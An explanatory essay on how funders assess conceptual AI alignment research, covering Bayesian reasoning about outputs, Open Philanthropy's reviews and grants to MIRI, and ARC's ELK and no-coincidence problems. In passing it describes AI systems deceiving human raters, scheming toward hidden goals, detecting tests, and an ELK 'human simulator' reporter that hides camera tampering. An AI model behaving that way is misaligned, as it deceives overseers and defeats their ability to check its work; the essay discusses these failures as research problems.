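# What funders accept as progress in conceptual AI alignment research

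## What is conceptual alignment research, and why do its funders need stand-ins for results?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, even where nobody can check each thing the system does. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the field as the study of how to build and deploy AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight (*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, 2026). The problem gets harder as systems get more capable, because a training method that works on a current model may fail on one that can mislead the people who check its work or detect when they are testing it.

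Much alignment research runs on experiments. Researchers measure how often a model cheats or deceives, change something in its training, and measure again. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), for instance, targeted ten known failures, took its scores from public benchmarks and automated auditing tools, and used 28 human researchers as a baseline. According to its limitations section, the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Quite a lot of alignment research is of this kind. Someone proposes a way for people to supervise a machine more capable than they are, or tries to define what honesty would mean in such a machine, and no experiment possible at the time can settle whether the idea is any good.

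In a 2025 essay on whether AI could safely take over alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorted research by the tools available for judging it. Some research aims to improve a number, such as a model's error in predicting text. Ordinary science requires more interpretation, but people can keep correcting their interpretations with experiments and mathematics. Carlsmith calls the remaining work conceptual research. Neither experiments nor formal methods (mathematics and logic) can evaluate it, so people can only think about it and argue. Typical examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly weak record of judging such work, because disagreements in those fields last so long.

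This definition does not depend on how abstract the work is. Einstein's theory of relativity was an enormous conceptual advance, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. An idea can also change category as technology improves. Carlsmith's list of conceptual work includes debate, a 2018 proposal in which two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Anyone who funded work on debate in 2018 was mostly paying for an argument, but better models have since made ideas of that kind easier to test.

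Carlsmith's definition of conceptual research excludes proved results, because other mathematicians can check a proof. But Carlsmith adds in a footnote that formal alignment work is often supposed to contribute the formalisation itself, meaning a mathematical object that captures some intuitive idea, and no proof can show that it captures the idea well. A funder gets the theorem and the formalisation in the same paper and has to judge both. So from here on, "conceptual alignment research" has a broader meaning that includes theorems: work on AI alignment that advances mainly by argument, definition and proof, without regular experimental feedback.

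### What researchers can show along the way

Funders of this work ultimately want safer AI, which comes late if it comes at all. Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, acknowledged in *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) that early fundamental research often takes many years, even decades, to yield techniques that people can use. It expected a typical project grant to last between six months and two years. Funders therefore have to decide whether to renew a grant well before they know whether the research has made AI safer. Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in 2026 to pursue theory-led alignment research, wrote that none of the existing theory nonprofits had yet changed how deep learning works at the scale of the most advanced models.

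Funders also cannot wait for the real test. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that nobody can safely put a powerful AI where it could do serious harm and watch what happens.

Funders fall back on intermediate outputs: things that a researcher can show them before anyone knows whether the research helps make AI safe. There are seven main kinds, each with an example here:

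- A problem statement. How should a reasoner assign probabilities to mathematical claims that it lacks the computing power to check? This is the problem of logical uncertainty, long a concern of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit known for theoretical alignment research.
- A counterexample. Developers train models by rewarding answers that human raters approve of, but a sufficiently capable model could win the same approval by deceiving the raters.
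- A definition. An AI agent is "scheming", for Bowkis and colleagues, if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective.
- A theorem. Resolution hopes to prove that certain training methods, under stated assumptions, bring the chance of unsafe behaviour down to a tolerable level once training time and data are large enough.
- An explanation. Research on AI capabilities has tight feedback loops because developers can usually measure what they want, while alignment researchers have to work with proxies and argue about how much the proxies mean.
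- A prediction. To invent a case, a theory of learning might imply, before anyone has looked, that models trained on a certain kind of data will all develop the same internal structure.
- A report of failure. Again as an invented case, a team gives up on an agenda after three years and publishes an account of the step it could not get past.

### Three questions about one output

An agenda is a research programme with a stated goal and a set of problems whose solutions are meant to lead to it. A funder can ask of each of these outputs whether it is correct, whether it advances the agenda it belongs to, and whether that agenda matters for AI risk.

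Suppose a researcher on the debate agenda proves that the honest side wins an idealised debate whenever both sides play as well as possible. Referees or proof-checking software can check whether the proof is correct. Whether it advances the agenda depends on what people already knew. If an older theorem proved the same result with weaker assumptions, the new proof adds almost nothing. The agenda could also still turn out to be irrelevant to real systems. Resolution makes this point about debate, arguing that the method is useless if the safe outcome exists in the mathematics but practical training never reaches it.

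Each of these questions needs a different kind of judge. A mathematician with no interest in AI can check the proof. Judging progress takes someone who knows the agenda well, and many of the people who do are working on it. Judging relevance requires a view about how developers will build powerful AI, and experts disagree about that. Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's theory work in 2016 and found it "especially difficult to evaluate". It assessed progress on the agenda separately from the agenda's relevance to AI risk. Bowkis and colleagues count choosing between research directions among the tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

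It matters which question a funder spends time on. Suppose, for illustration, that a result has a 95% chance of being correct and a 50% chance of advancing its agenda if it is correct, and that the agenda has a 20% chance of mattering. The chance that all three hold is 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 9.5%. Perfect proof-checking would raise that only to 10%, while evidence that moved the agenda's chance of mattering from 20% to 30% would raise it to about 14%. When the output is a theorem, correctness is usually the easiest of the three to investigate, but in this example investigating it helps the least. The balance may be different for a long informal argument, which may well be wrong and which no software can check.

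### How far an output should move a funder

Producing an output and making progress are different things. Good researchers can have nothing to show for a while, and researchers who are getting nowhere can still write papers. Probability theory has a standard way to handle this:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(output | progress) / P(output | no progress)

The prior odds are the funder's odds, before seeing the output, that the research has made real progress. P(output | progress) is the probability that the output would appear if the research had made progress, and P(output | no progress) is the probability that it would appear if the research had not. The fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the output is no evidence either way, however impressive it looks.

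Suppose a funder puts the odds that a grant's research is making progress at 1:4, a probability of 20%. The researcher then publishes a theorem. The funder thinks such a theorem had a 0.6 chance of appearing if the work was progressing and a 0.2 chance if it was not. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3, so the odds become 3:4 and the probability of progress rises to about 43%. If such theorems become easy to produce, so that a researcher making no progress would publish one with probability 0.5, the ratio drops to 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. The odds then become 1.2:4 and the probability of progress reaches only about 23%, even though the theorem is the same and its proof may be just as sound.

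A report without a theorem is also evidence. In the original version of the example, the chance of no theorem is 0.4 if there is progress and 0.8 if there is none, so a report without one halves the odds of progress and lowers its probability from 20% to about 11%. Once theorems are easy to produce, such a report lowers the probability only to about 17%. The funder then learns less from the grant whether or not a theorem appears.

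Several outputs can add up to stronger evidence, but only to the extent that each one adds something new. Two theorems with a ratio of 3 each would take the funder from 20% to 69% if they were independent, meaning that seeing one made the other more likely only through what it showed about progress. Two papers by one team that rest on the same formalisation are unlikely to be independent in this way, because both fail if the formalisation misses the idea it was meant to capture.

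In practice a funder has to guess these probabilities. The formula is still useful because it makes the funder consider the one that is easy to forget, the probability that capable people who were getting nowhere would have produced the same output. It also shows why expertise helps. A reviewer who can tell a deep theorem from a routine one can assign them different ratios, while a reviewer who sees only that a paper exists has to give both the same ratio, probably one not far above 1.

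AI is now changing that forgotten term. Resolution wrote in its launch announcement that frontier models had begun to make progress in mathematical research, citing the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. It also suggested that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that models were still worse than the best human researchers at judging which theorems to prove. If so, a new proof has lost more of its value as evidence than a well-chosen definition has.

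The probability needed to justify a grant is a separate question. EA Funds, which runs several pooled donation funds, expects most early-stage grants to return little or nothing and a few large successes to make up for the rest. A funder with that outlook may be satisfied with a probability of 23%.

### Who the funders are

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder, and its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. Those totals include a lot of experimental work.

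Coefficient Giving seems to have become more interested in theory. Its 2025 call welcomed theoretical study of why models generalise well or badly, but it set a high bar for conceptual work on AI risk and for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, and encouraged applicants with a choice to pick something else. In 2026 it approved $160 million for Resolution, its largest AI safety grant, and an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that would draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. The Tsimerman grant took 12 days from the first conversation, so the decision must have rested largely on who was asking. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and the need for computing power, rather than on research output.

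AISI ran the Alignment Project, a grant programme backed by a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropies. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, partly to support "conceptual approaches" outside the big AI companies, according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. The UK government announced the first 60 awards on February 20, 2026. AISI chose them from more than 800 applications, which it first screened for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now lists the programme as closed and unlikely to run again in 2026. Members of the AISI team behind the programme later co-founded Resolution, a sign of how few people can do this work or judge it.

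Smaller sums have mattered a good deal to independent researchers. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made more than 820 grants from 2017 on, totalling just under $35 million, many of them to individuals. Its managers decided in 2026 to close it. They didn't pass the name to a new team because, according to *Closing the LTFF*, the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. EA Funds has started a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Other sources include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the investor Jaan Tallinn finances, and the foundation Schmidt Sciences. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts their AI safety giving in 2025 at roughly $35 million and $10 million respectively.

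What a funder needs to see, and when, depends on the type of funding. A project grant pays for a described piece of work, and the funder can compare the outputs with the description. Under one set of UK AISI grant terms, monthly payments also depend on reports against milestones. General support funds a whole organisation and leaves it free to change direction, so the funder has to judge the organisation's entire record. A stipend covers one person's living costs, often before that person has much of a record to judge. With a prize, the funder pays only once the output exists, but has to decide beforehand what will count as an answer. MIRI told Open Philanthropy in 2016 that it would like to put $5 million into prizes for open technical questions, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), another US nonprofit that works on alignment theory, has run prize contests.

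## What happened when Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's theory papers?

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to decide how much money to give MIRI. Since 2013 MIRI had mostly worked on Agent Foundations, a research agenda aimed at a mathematical theory of how a highly reliable machine would reason and make decisions, whether or not any real computer could run it. One option was a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. MIRI's budget at the time was about $2 million a year.

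Few people had the background to judge MIRI's research, because MIRI worked outside mainstream academia and often studied problems that belonged to no academic subfield. Open Philanthropy organised a review, then published its reasoning and most of the reviews. This is still the best-documented case of a funder judging conceptual alignment research.

### Who reviewed what

MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it thought especially noteworthy:

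- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, presented theorem-proving software that can reason about its own proofs. Gödel's theorems show that no such system can vouch for itself completely, so Fallenstein and Kumar built a tower of assumptions in which each level vouches for the one below. The motivating example was a program that checks a new version of itself before installing it.
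- *Inductive Coherence*, by Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues, gave a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims while respecting the logic that connects them. If two claims exclude each other, their probabilities add up to at most 1, even before anyone knows which is true.
- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Garrabrant and two colleagues, gave a way to learn patterns from answers that arrive late. After seeing enough digits of π, a reasoner should think a distant digit as likely to be 5 as 3.
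- *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy, proposed a probabilistic notion of an approximation algorithm.
- Logical induction, a result that MIRI had not yet written up, combined the advantages of *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* in one method.

At Open Philanthropy's request, the selection favoured papers by newer staff, because the grant would pay for new hires and the funder wanted to see what they might produce. Older papers also raised a possible conflict of interest, because Paul Christiano, who by then advised Open Philanthropy, might have co-written some of them with MIRI.

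The review had four technical advisors: Christiano, Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Two of them read each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers, though Open Philanthropy found only one person with the right background for the theorem-prover paper. MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep logical induction confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, reviewed that result, after an in-person presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and why it might make AI safer. At the end of the review, the advisors met for a day with Dewey, lead investigator Nick Beckstead and executive director Holden Karnofsky.

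Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, reproduced the email in which Beckstead explained who would answer which question in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016). The external reviewers would judge whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new, how hard they were to get, and how much they added to the understanding of reasoning with limited computing power. Beckstead did not ask the reviewers about AI risk. He asked the advisors how much progress the results made on MIRI's agenda, setting aside whether the agenda was any good, and how much it would help with AI risk to get more results like these.

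The external reviewers had to describe how difficult the work was by saying who could do it and how long it would take, such as a graduate student in their department in a month, or only a few people in the field in six months.

### What the reviewers found

Overall, the reviewers judged the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy summarised its advisors' view of the papers' total output as what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors thought a supervised student would have produced substantially more.

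The theorem-prover paper was the exception. Its external reviewer called the results an important milestone and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. The reviewer's reservations were that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on an actual self-updating program and seemed not to have built a component that such a program would need. The report appears in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016).

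*Inductive Coherence* got weaker reviews. One external reviewer thought the theorems seemed correct and the writing clear, but saw no reason to care about the properties the paper's definition required. The method also took doubly exponential time, which makes it far too slow to use in practice, and a user who stopped it early probably couldn't tell how far its answer was from the final one. The other external reviewer wanted natural examples in which the new method gave sensible probabilities and older methods did not.

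*Asymptotic Convergence* did worst. One reviewer found several problems in the proof of its main theorem. For instance, the proof applied an inequality that holds for fixed numbers to a random one. The reviewer suspected that the proof could be repaired with considerable effort. Soares conceded that the proof was a bit lax, and MIRI published clarifications and updated the paper.

The two external reviewers of *Asymptotic Convergence* also disagreed about how hard its results were to produce. One wrote that any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results in a day or two. The other, who had found the specific errors, thought an expert would need a couple of weeks to replicate the results and a month or two to write them up correctly.

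The advisors generally didn't believe that solving the Agent Foundations problems would be crucial for reducing AI risk. There was a strong consensus that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its conclusion about the work's relevance particularly tentative, and some advisors thought versions of the agenda could be quite valuable if researchers pursued them well.

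One advisor thought the theorem-prover paper looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but still rated it less promising than usual as safety research. This advisor expected AI systems to reason mainly by heuristics, using logic when it helps, and so thought the obstacle the paper addressed would probably never arise. Another advisor was also sceptical about the obstacle, but considered the paper a meaningful step forward if the obstacle was real, and about as promising as other safety proposals.

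### Why MIRI got $500,000 anyway

Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year, mainly because of its reservations about the research. It thought it could make a case for any amount between zero and $1.5 million, and settled on $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal.

Much of the case for a grant rested on reasons other than the five results. MIRI had written at length about the problem of giving AI the right values as early as 2001, when very few others did, and the advisors and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some support for this early work. It had also inspired or helped other researchers whose work Open Philanthropy valued. A grant would increase the number of people working on AI risk and the variety of their views. MIRI shared Open Philanthropy's values and could use the money quickly. Its senior staff had also spent a lot of time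 on the review, and Open Philanthropy wanted to compensate them for it.

Two other reasons did concern research. Little work on MIRI's new machine learning agenda existed yet, so Open Philanthropy had not reviewed it thoroughly and might come to like it better. Open Philanthropy also doubted its own assessment, because Christiano, who had thought about the relevant topics for longer than the other advisors, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

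The grant is poor evidence that Open Philanthropy accepted the papers as progress. It chose the amount partly as a signal, making it large enough to show that it saw substantial value in MIRI but too small to meet all of MIRI's funding needs. It expected to recommend similar sums to its stronger academic grantees, but added that MIRI's research alone did not justify the comparison. To make a longer commitment in two years' time, it would probably need a stronger and more easily evaluated case for the theory's relevance, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit.

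### Soares's forecasts

Before the reviews came in, Beckstead asked Soares to predict them and to say which results a funder should find informative. Soares gave probabilities that external reviewers would find each paper bad, "meh" or good, but warned that he hadn't thought very hard about the numbers.

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What the external reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Theorems seemed correct, but neither reviewer was excited |
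| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Problems in the proofs; little importance |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed, counting the advisors' reviews too |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | Technically impressive |

The forecasts hold up fairly well. If the four outcomes were independent, they implied about a 50% chance that no paper would impress (0.80 × 0.92 × 0.75 × 0.90), so one success out of four was no surprise. Soares also foresaw some of the objections, expecting reviewers to say that *Inductive Coherence* was sound but that they didn't see the point of the problem, and that *Asymptotic Convergence* ignored obvious simplifications from its field.

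He was wrong about which paper would succeed. He thought most reviewers would not understand the theorem-prover paper, but its one external reviewer understood it very well. He also wrote that he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws.

MIRI (2016) acknowledged that the reviews were generally negative and described them as mostly in line with these forecasts. Open Philanthropy recorded that MIRI had also made a stronger claim, that the reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If that is true, poor reviews are only weak evidence of a lack of progress.

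Soares believed that MIRI had made progress, so his forecasts can be used as estimates of the probability of each review given progress. Suppose also that work without progress never gets a good review, which makes a lukewarm or bad review count as heavily as possible against MIRI. Such a review then has a likelihood ratio of 0.92/1 for *Asymptotic Convergence* and 0.80/1 for *Inductive Coherence*. If the two reviews are treated as independent, a funder who began with a 20% probability of progress would lower it only to about 16% after both. If all four papers had received lukewarm or bad reviews, the probability would still have been about 11%.

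If Soares's numbers are correct, MIRI was right, but they come from the organisation that wanted the grant. A funder might reasonably think that real progress would impress a qualified reviewer 60% of the time, in which case a single disappointing review lowers the probability of real progress from 20% to about 9%. How much a review should count depends on how easily a competent outsider can recognise progress in this field, and the two sides disagreed about that.

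There are some reasons to doubt the strong version of MIRI's claim. When Open Philanthropy found a reviewer whose expertise closely matched a paper, that reviewer saw its merits from the text alone. Even a reviewer who misunderstands why MIRI cares about a problem can still give useful information by pointing out errors in a proof or the lack of a natural example. Dewey later observed that the reviewers' descriptions of the papers seemed thoughtful and accurate, which would be odd if they had simply failed to understand the papers. In MIRI's favor, it made its prediction in advance, so the prediction was not an excuse invented after the reviews.

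### Were these the right papers?

According to MIRI, *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* had led directly to logical induction, a more significant result. Soares agreed with the reviewers that neither paper was particularly compelling on its own. Each described something a good reasoner should be able to do, and he thought the discovery was that the simple methods for doing these two things were incompatible. He had counted the papers as one result, but Open Philanthropy had them reviewed separately, by different external reviewers.

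Soares had given *Asymptotic Convergence* only an 8% chance of a good external review because he thought the paper by itself contained little evidence about MIRI's output. Open Philanthropy thought he was discounting only the outside reviews, not those of its own advisors. MIRI was surprised when Open Philanthropy gave the advisors' reviews a lot of weight. Soares later called this an honest miscommunication.

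He also said that he would have chosen differently if the aim had been to impress. MIRI had submitted *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, a paper on a known problem in game theory, which he gave at least a 40% chance of a good review. Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet other criteria. There was little else to choose from, because MIRI had published only ten papers directly related to its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016.

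A critic of MIRI replied that this was a strange mistake. The critic argued that donors had long worried about the technical quality of MIRI's work, so MIRI should have pushed for whatever academics would rate most highly. The critic also found it hard to imagine a fairer evaluation, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before and Dewey had spent 100 hours on the review. The critic thought a simpler explanation for the reviews was that the research wasn't very good.

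Both sides have a point, because they were judging different things. Soares said that the proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* had taken less than a week. For him, the impressive part was noticing that the two abilities were separate and that the obvious ways of getting one ruled out the other. The reviewers mostly estimated how long it would take to prove the theorem once someone had posed the question, which is much easier to judge in hindsight than how hard the question was to find. Even so, one advisor who had read about the conflict in a MIRI blog post thought it was perhaps more interesting than the paper itself, but was still not very optimistic.

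One donor to MIRI, who knew the mathematics PhD students at Oxford, thought the comparison with a graduate student was quite unfair. He found it plausible that MIRI's output matched that of some of the most talented of those students, whereas the wording suggested a much lower standard. He argued that a large part of the work in a new field is giving a vague problem a technical form, after which the proofs may be easy. He would have been delighted if a student working alone on AI safety for a few years had produced what MIRI had.

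One of the reviewers replied to the donor that they had not counted papers, and that he and at least some of the others cared a great deal about building theory. As evidence, he pointed to the external reviewer who had asked why the properties in *Inductive Coherence* were the right ones, a question about the definition rather than the difficulty of the proofs. The donor accepted that the review had been significantly concerned with theory-building, but the two still differed on how to treat unclear work. The donor was inclined to assume that MIRI had something valuable and explained it badly. He thought Open Philanthropy suspected that if MIRI could not explain the value, there might not be much of it.

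### Dewey's 2017 assessment

Open Philanthropy had promised to say more about its doubts. In 2017, Dewey published his own view of "highly reliable agent design", MIRI's name for the part of its agenda that all five results belonged to. He warned that some of what he wrote was very likely mistaken.

He began by making the best case he could for the work. Advanced AI will have an enormous impact, and people may be unable to intervene once a system is capable enough. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how such a system should reason and decide will make many mistakes, and even small ones could be catastrophic. They should therefore develop that account first. Soares thought this was a decent summary of MIRI's position.

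Dewey's main objection was that the theory probably wouldn't apply to the systems people build. MIRI was looking for complete descriptions of good reasoning, derived from a set of axioms. Some already existed, such as AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, but Dewey had found no case in which anyone had used one to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. He reasoned that if the mature theory was going to work for advanced AI, some early piece of it should already be useful for current AI, especially if current and advanced systems are similar.

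He also thought that a practical system could only approximate the ideal, and that the approximation might require too many resources or lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. Even if a neural network could in principle be described as approximating some ideal reasoner, that description might not help anyone understand how the network could fail.

Soares replied that basic theory had often proved useful, citing Shannon, Turing and Bayes. He said AIXI had had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field was already using. Dewey suggested testing whether MIRI's theory could show how systems like AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, might fail. AlphaGo has to estimate the result of a search too large to complete, which is a kind of logical uncertainty. Success on this kind of test was the most likely thing to raise Dewey's estimate, and a funder could look for it within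 the term of a grant.

Dewey gave an overall probability of about 20% that the theory would significantly help people build aligned AI, if it became highly mature and researchers did relatively little other alignment work. In making this estimate, he also considered how few AI researchers had become advocates of the work.

Allowing for other alignment research lowered the estimate to about 10%. Dewey was more hopeful about training AI systems to reason in ways that humans demonstrate or approve of, and he thought MIRI's theory would add little if that worked. One commenter objected that this approach might look better only because fewer people had looked for flaws in it. Christiano, whose ideas Dewey had relied on, replied that his proposals were easier to criticise because they were concrete, and that MIRI would eventually face many of the same problems.

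The 10% assumes that the theory reaches maturity. The chance that a particular grant would help is lower, because MIRI might not get the theory that far and the grant might not make the difference. Dewey still favoured funding some of this work, because few others were likely to pay for it and 10% is not a small chance of helping with such an important problem. He wanted enough of the work to continue for evidence about its applicability to accumulate. MIRI already seemed to him about the right size for that, and he was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

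### The grant of $3.75 million

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. At $1.25 million a year, the grant was slightly less than the annual sum Open Philanthropy had rejected in 2016, though the total was larger. MIRI had written up logical induction since that rejection, which was an important change in its research.

Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for renewing the grant early and increasing it. First, a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety had written a very positive review of logical induction. Both the field and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors considered this researcher outstanding, and Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. Second, Open Philanthropy had since made more grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI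 would no longer look like such a strong endorsement.

The size of the grant depended on more than the review. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), $1.25 million was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend each year, and the increase depended on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy (2019) later added $2,652,500 over two years.

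If MIRI was right that good work in this field usually gets poor reviews, an excellent review is more striking, but its weight also depends on how many people the funder asked. Suppose an outstanding researcher has a 30% chance of loving a result that represents real progress and a 5% chance of loving one that doesn't. If the funder asked only one person and that person loved the result, the likelihood ratio is 6. If it asked ten people and at least one loved it, the ratio is only about 2.4, because ten people will often include one enthusiast even when the result isn't real progress. Open Philanthropy did not say on the grant page how many people it had approached. When an outside researcher asked for the reasoning behind the review, it replied that it did not have permission to share that or the reviewer's name.

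Open Philanthropy concluded from the review that it now had a much more robust case for thinking that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A single well-qualified enthusiast can support that claim even if most experts disagree, because it is about a small chance of a large success. Open Philanthropy wrote that it was still sceptical of the value of MIRI's research, based on the balance of its advisors' opinions and arguments.

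## When does a well-posed problem count as a result?

The donor who defended MIRI's papers thought that much of the work in a new field is giving vague problems a technical form. If that is right, funders should sometimes count a question as progress even when nobody has answered it. But questions are easy to pose, so most lists of open problems are weak evidence of progress.

"How do we stop an AI from deceiving us?" is too vague to work on. To make it precise, a researcher has to state the assumptions, such as what the AI can work out and what its overseers can see, and give a test that a stranger could use to check whether a proposed answer succeeds. The researcher should also say what a solution would make possible, and show the first few attempts and why they fail, because a problem that nobody has tried may be easy. A funder might look first at the explanation of why the obvious answers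 fail, because it is much harder to write without understanding the problem than a list of assumptions is.

### Eliciting Latent Knowledge

In December 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu published ARC's best-known problem statement, *Eliciting latent knowledge*. The problem, usually called ELK, is how to train a model to report things it knows that people can't see for themselves.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. The vault has a camera and many mechanisms for stopping thieves, which are too complicated for the owners to operate, so an AI operates them. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people, then carries them out.

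After some actions, the diamond is missing but the footage still appears to show it in place, because someone has tampered with the camera or left a convincing fake. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, and in that sense it contains the information that the diamond is gone.

The natural remedy is to add a second output to the predictor. This output, called the reporter, uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer. For example, they might have a weaker AI run the vault, since its attempts at tampering would be obvious. They hope that a reporter that learns to answer easy questions truthfully will do the same with hard ones.

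Two very different reporters would pass this training. A "direct translator" takes what the predictor has worked out and puts it into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions, and gives that as the answer. An illustration:

| What happens | Camera shows | Direct translator: still there? | Human simulator: still there? |
|---|---|---|---|
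| Training: a quiet night | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a theft in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Later: a theft behind a faked picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

Training changes a reporter according to its errors on the training cases, and neither reporter makes any. More examples of the same kind would not help. If the people labelling the examples make mistakes, the human simulator scores better, because it reproduces the mistakes.

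ELK does well on most of the requirements for a crisp problem. To make the failure precise, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram that uses probabilities to link each variable to the ones it depends on. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human has one for where the diamond is. A truthful reporter computes the human's variable from the predictor's. They admit that no real model will be this tidy, but argue that a method meant to work in the worst case must not fail in a simple case that could happen, and that a messier model would probably not make honesty any easier. A solution must also need only a little more computation than training the same AI without it.

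The test for success is less precise. To defeat a proposal, a critic has to describe a case in which the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. A proposal succeeds if nobody finds such a case after trying hard, so the verdict depends on who has tried. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed nine awkward features of the world that a proposal had to handle, but still said the rules "aren't fully precise". Training on easy questions was only the first of a series of failed attempts in the report, each with its own counterexample.

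*ARC's first technical report*, which announced ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge, gave the main contribution as a set of possible approaches and a more precise discussion of why the problem seemed hard and important. ARC did not say it had discovered the problem, and noted that many researchers had pointed to similar ones over the previous decade. A funder can check whether such a discussion is more precise by reading the older accounts and asking whether a newcomer could have seen from them why training on easy questions fails.

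A problem stated this precisely can still be hard to test. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor thought ELK made sense as philosophy but had trouble turning it into experiments on current models.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC wanted mathematical problems as well as thought experiments. One open problem is how to formalise the presumption that quantities are independent until someone finds a reason why they aren't, which ARC described as central to its approach to ELK. The same line of work includes the computational no-coincidence conjecture, a fully formal problem that Eric Neyman set out in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025).

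The informal idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, rather than 10%, mathematicians would expect an explanation, though perhaps not a proof.

Neyman's version is about reversible circuits, which turn one string of bits into another through simple steps that can each be undone. Take a circuit C whose input and output are both 3n bits long. The coincidence, P(C), is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. According to the conjecture, there is a checking procedure V that runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size), takes a circuit and a string of advice π, and meets two conditions:

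- For every circuit C with property P, some advice π of polynomial length makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

P is outrageously unlikely to hold by chance. When n is 10, about a million inputs (2²⁰) end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should do so. The chance that none does is roughly e^(−1024), or 1 in 10^445. Some circuits do have the property, but for a visible reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones. The advice π is supposed to identify structure of this kind.

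The 99% matters because at 100% the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists, and ARC, think is false. At 99%, V is allowed some false alarms, so it only has to detect structure that might explain why a circuit has property P, without proving that it does.

ARC cares about this because a trained neural network is also surprising. It makes far smaller errors on its training data than a random network would, and ARC wants to explain that from the network's internal structure. ARC hopes to use these explanations, which people would not need to understand, in calculations such as estimates of how often a model will fail in some rare and dangerous way. If every outrageous coincidence in a circuit has a short explanation, it is more plausible that the behaviour of a trained network has one too.

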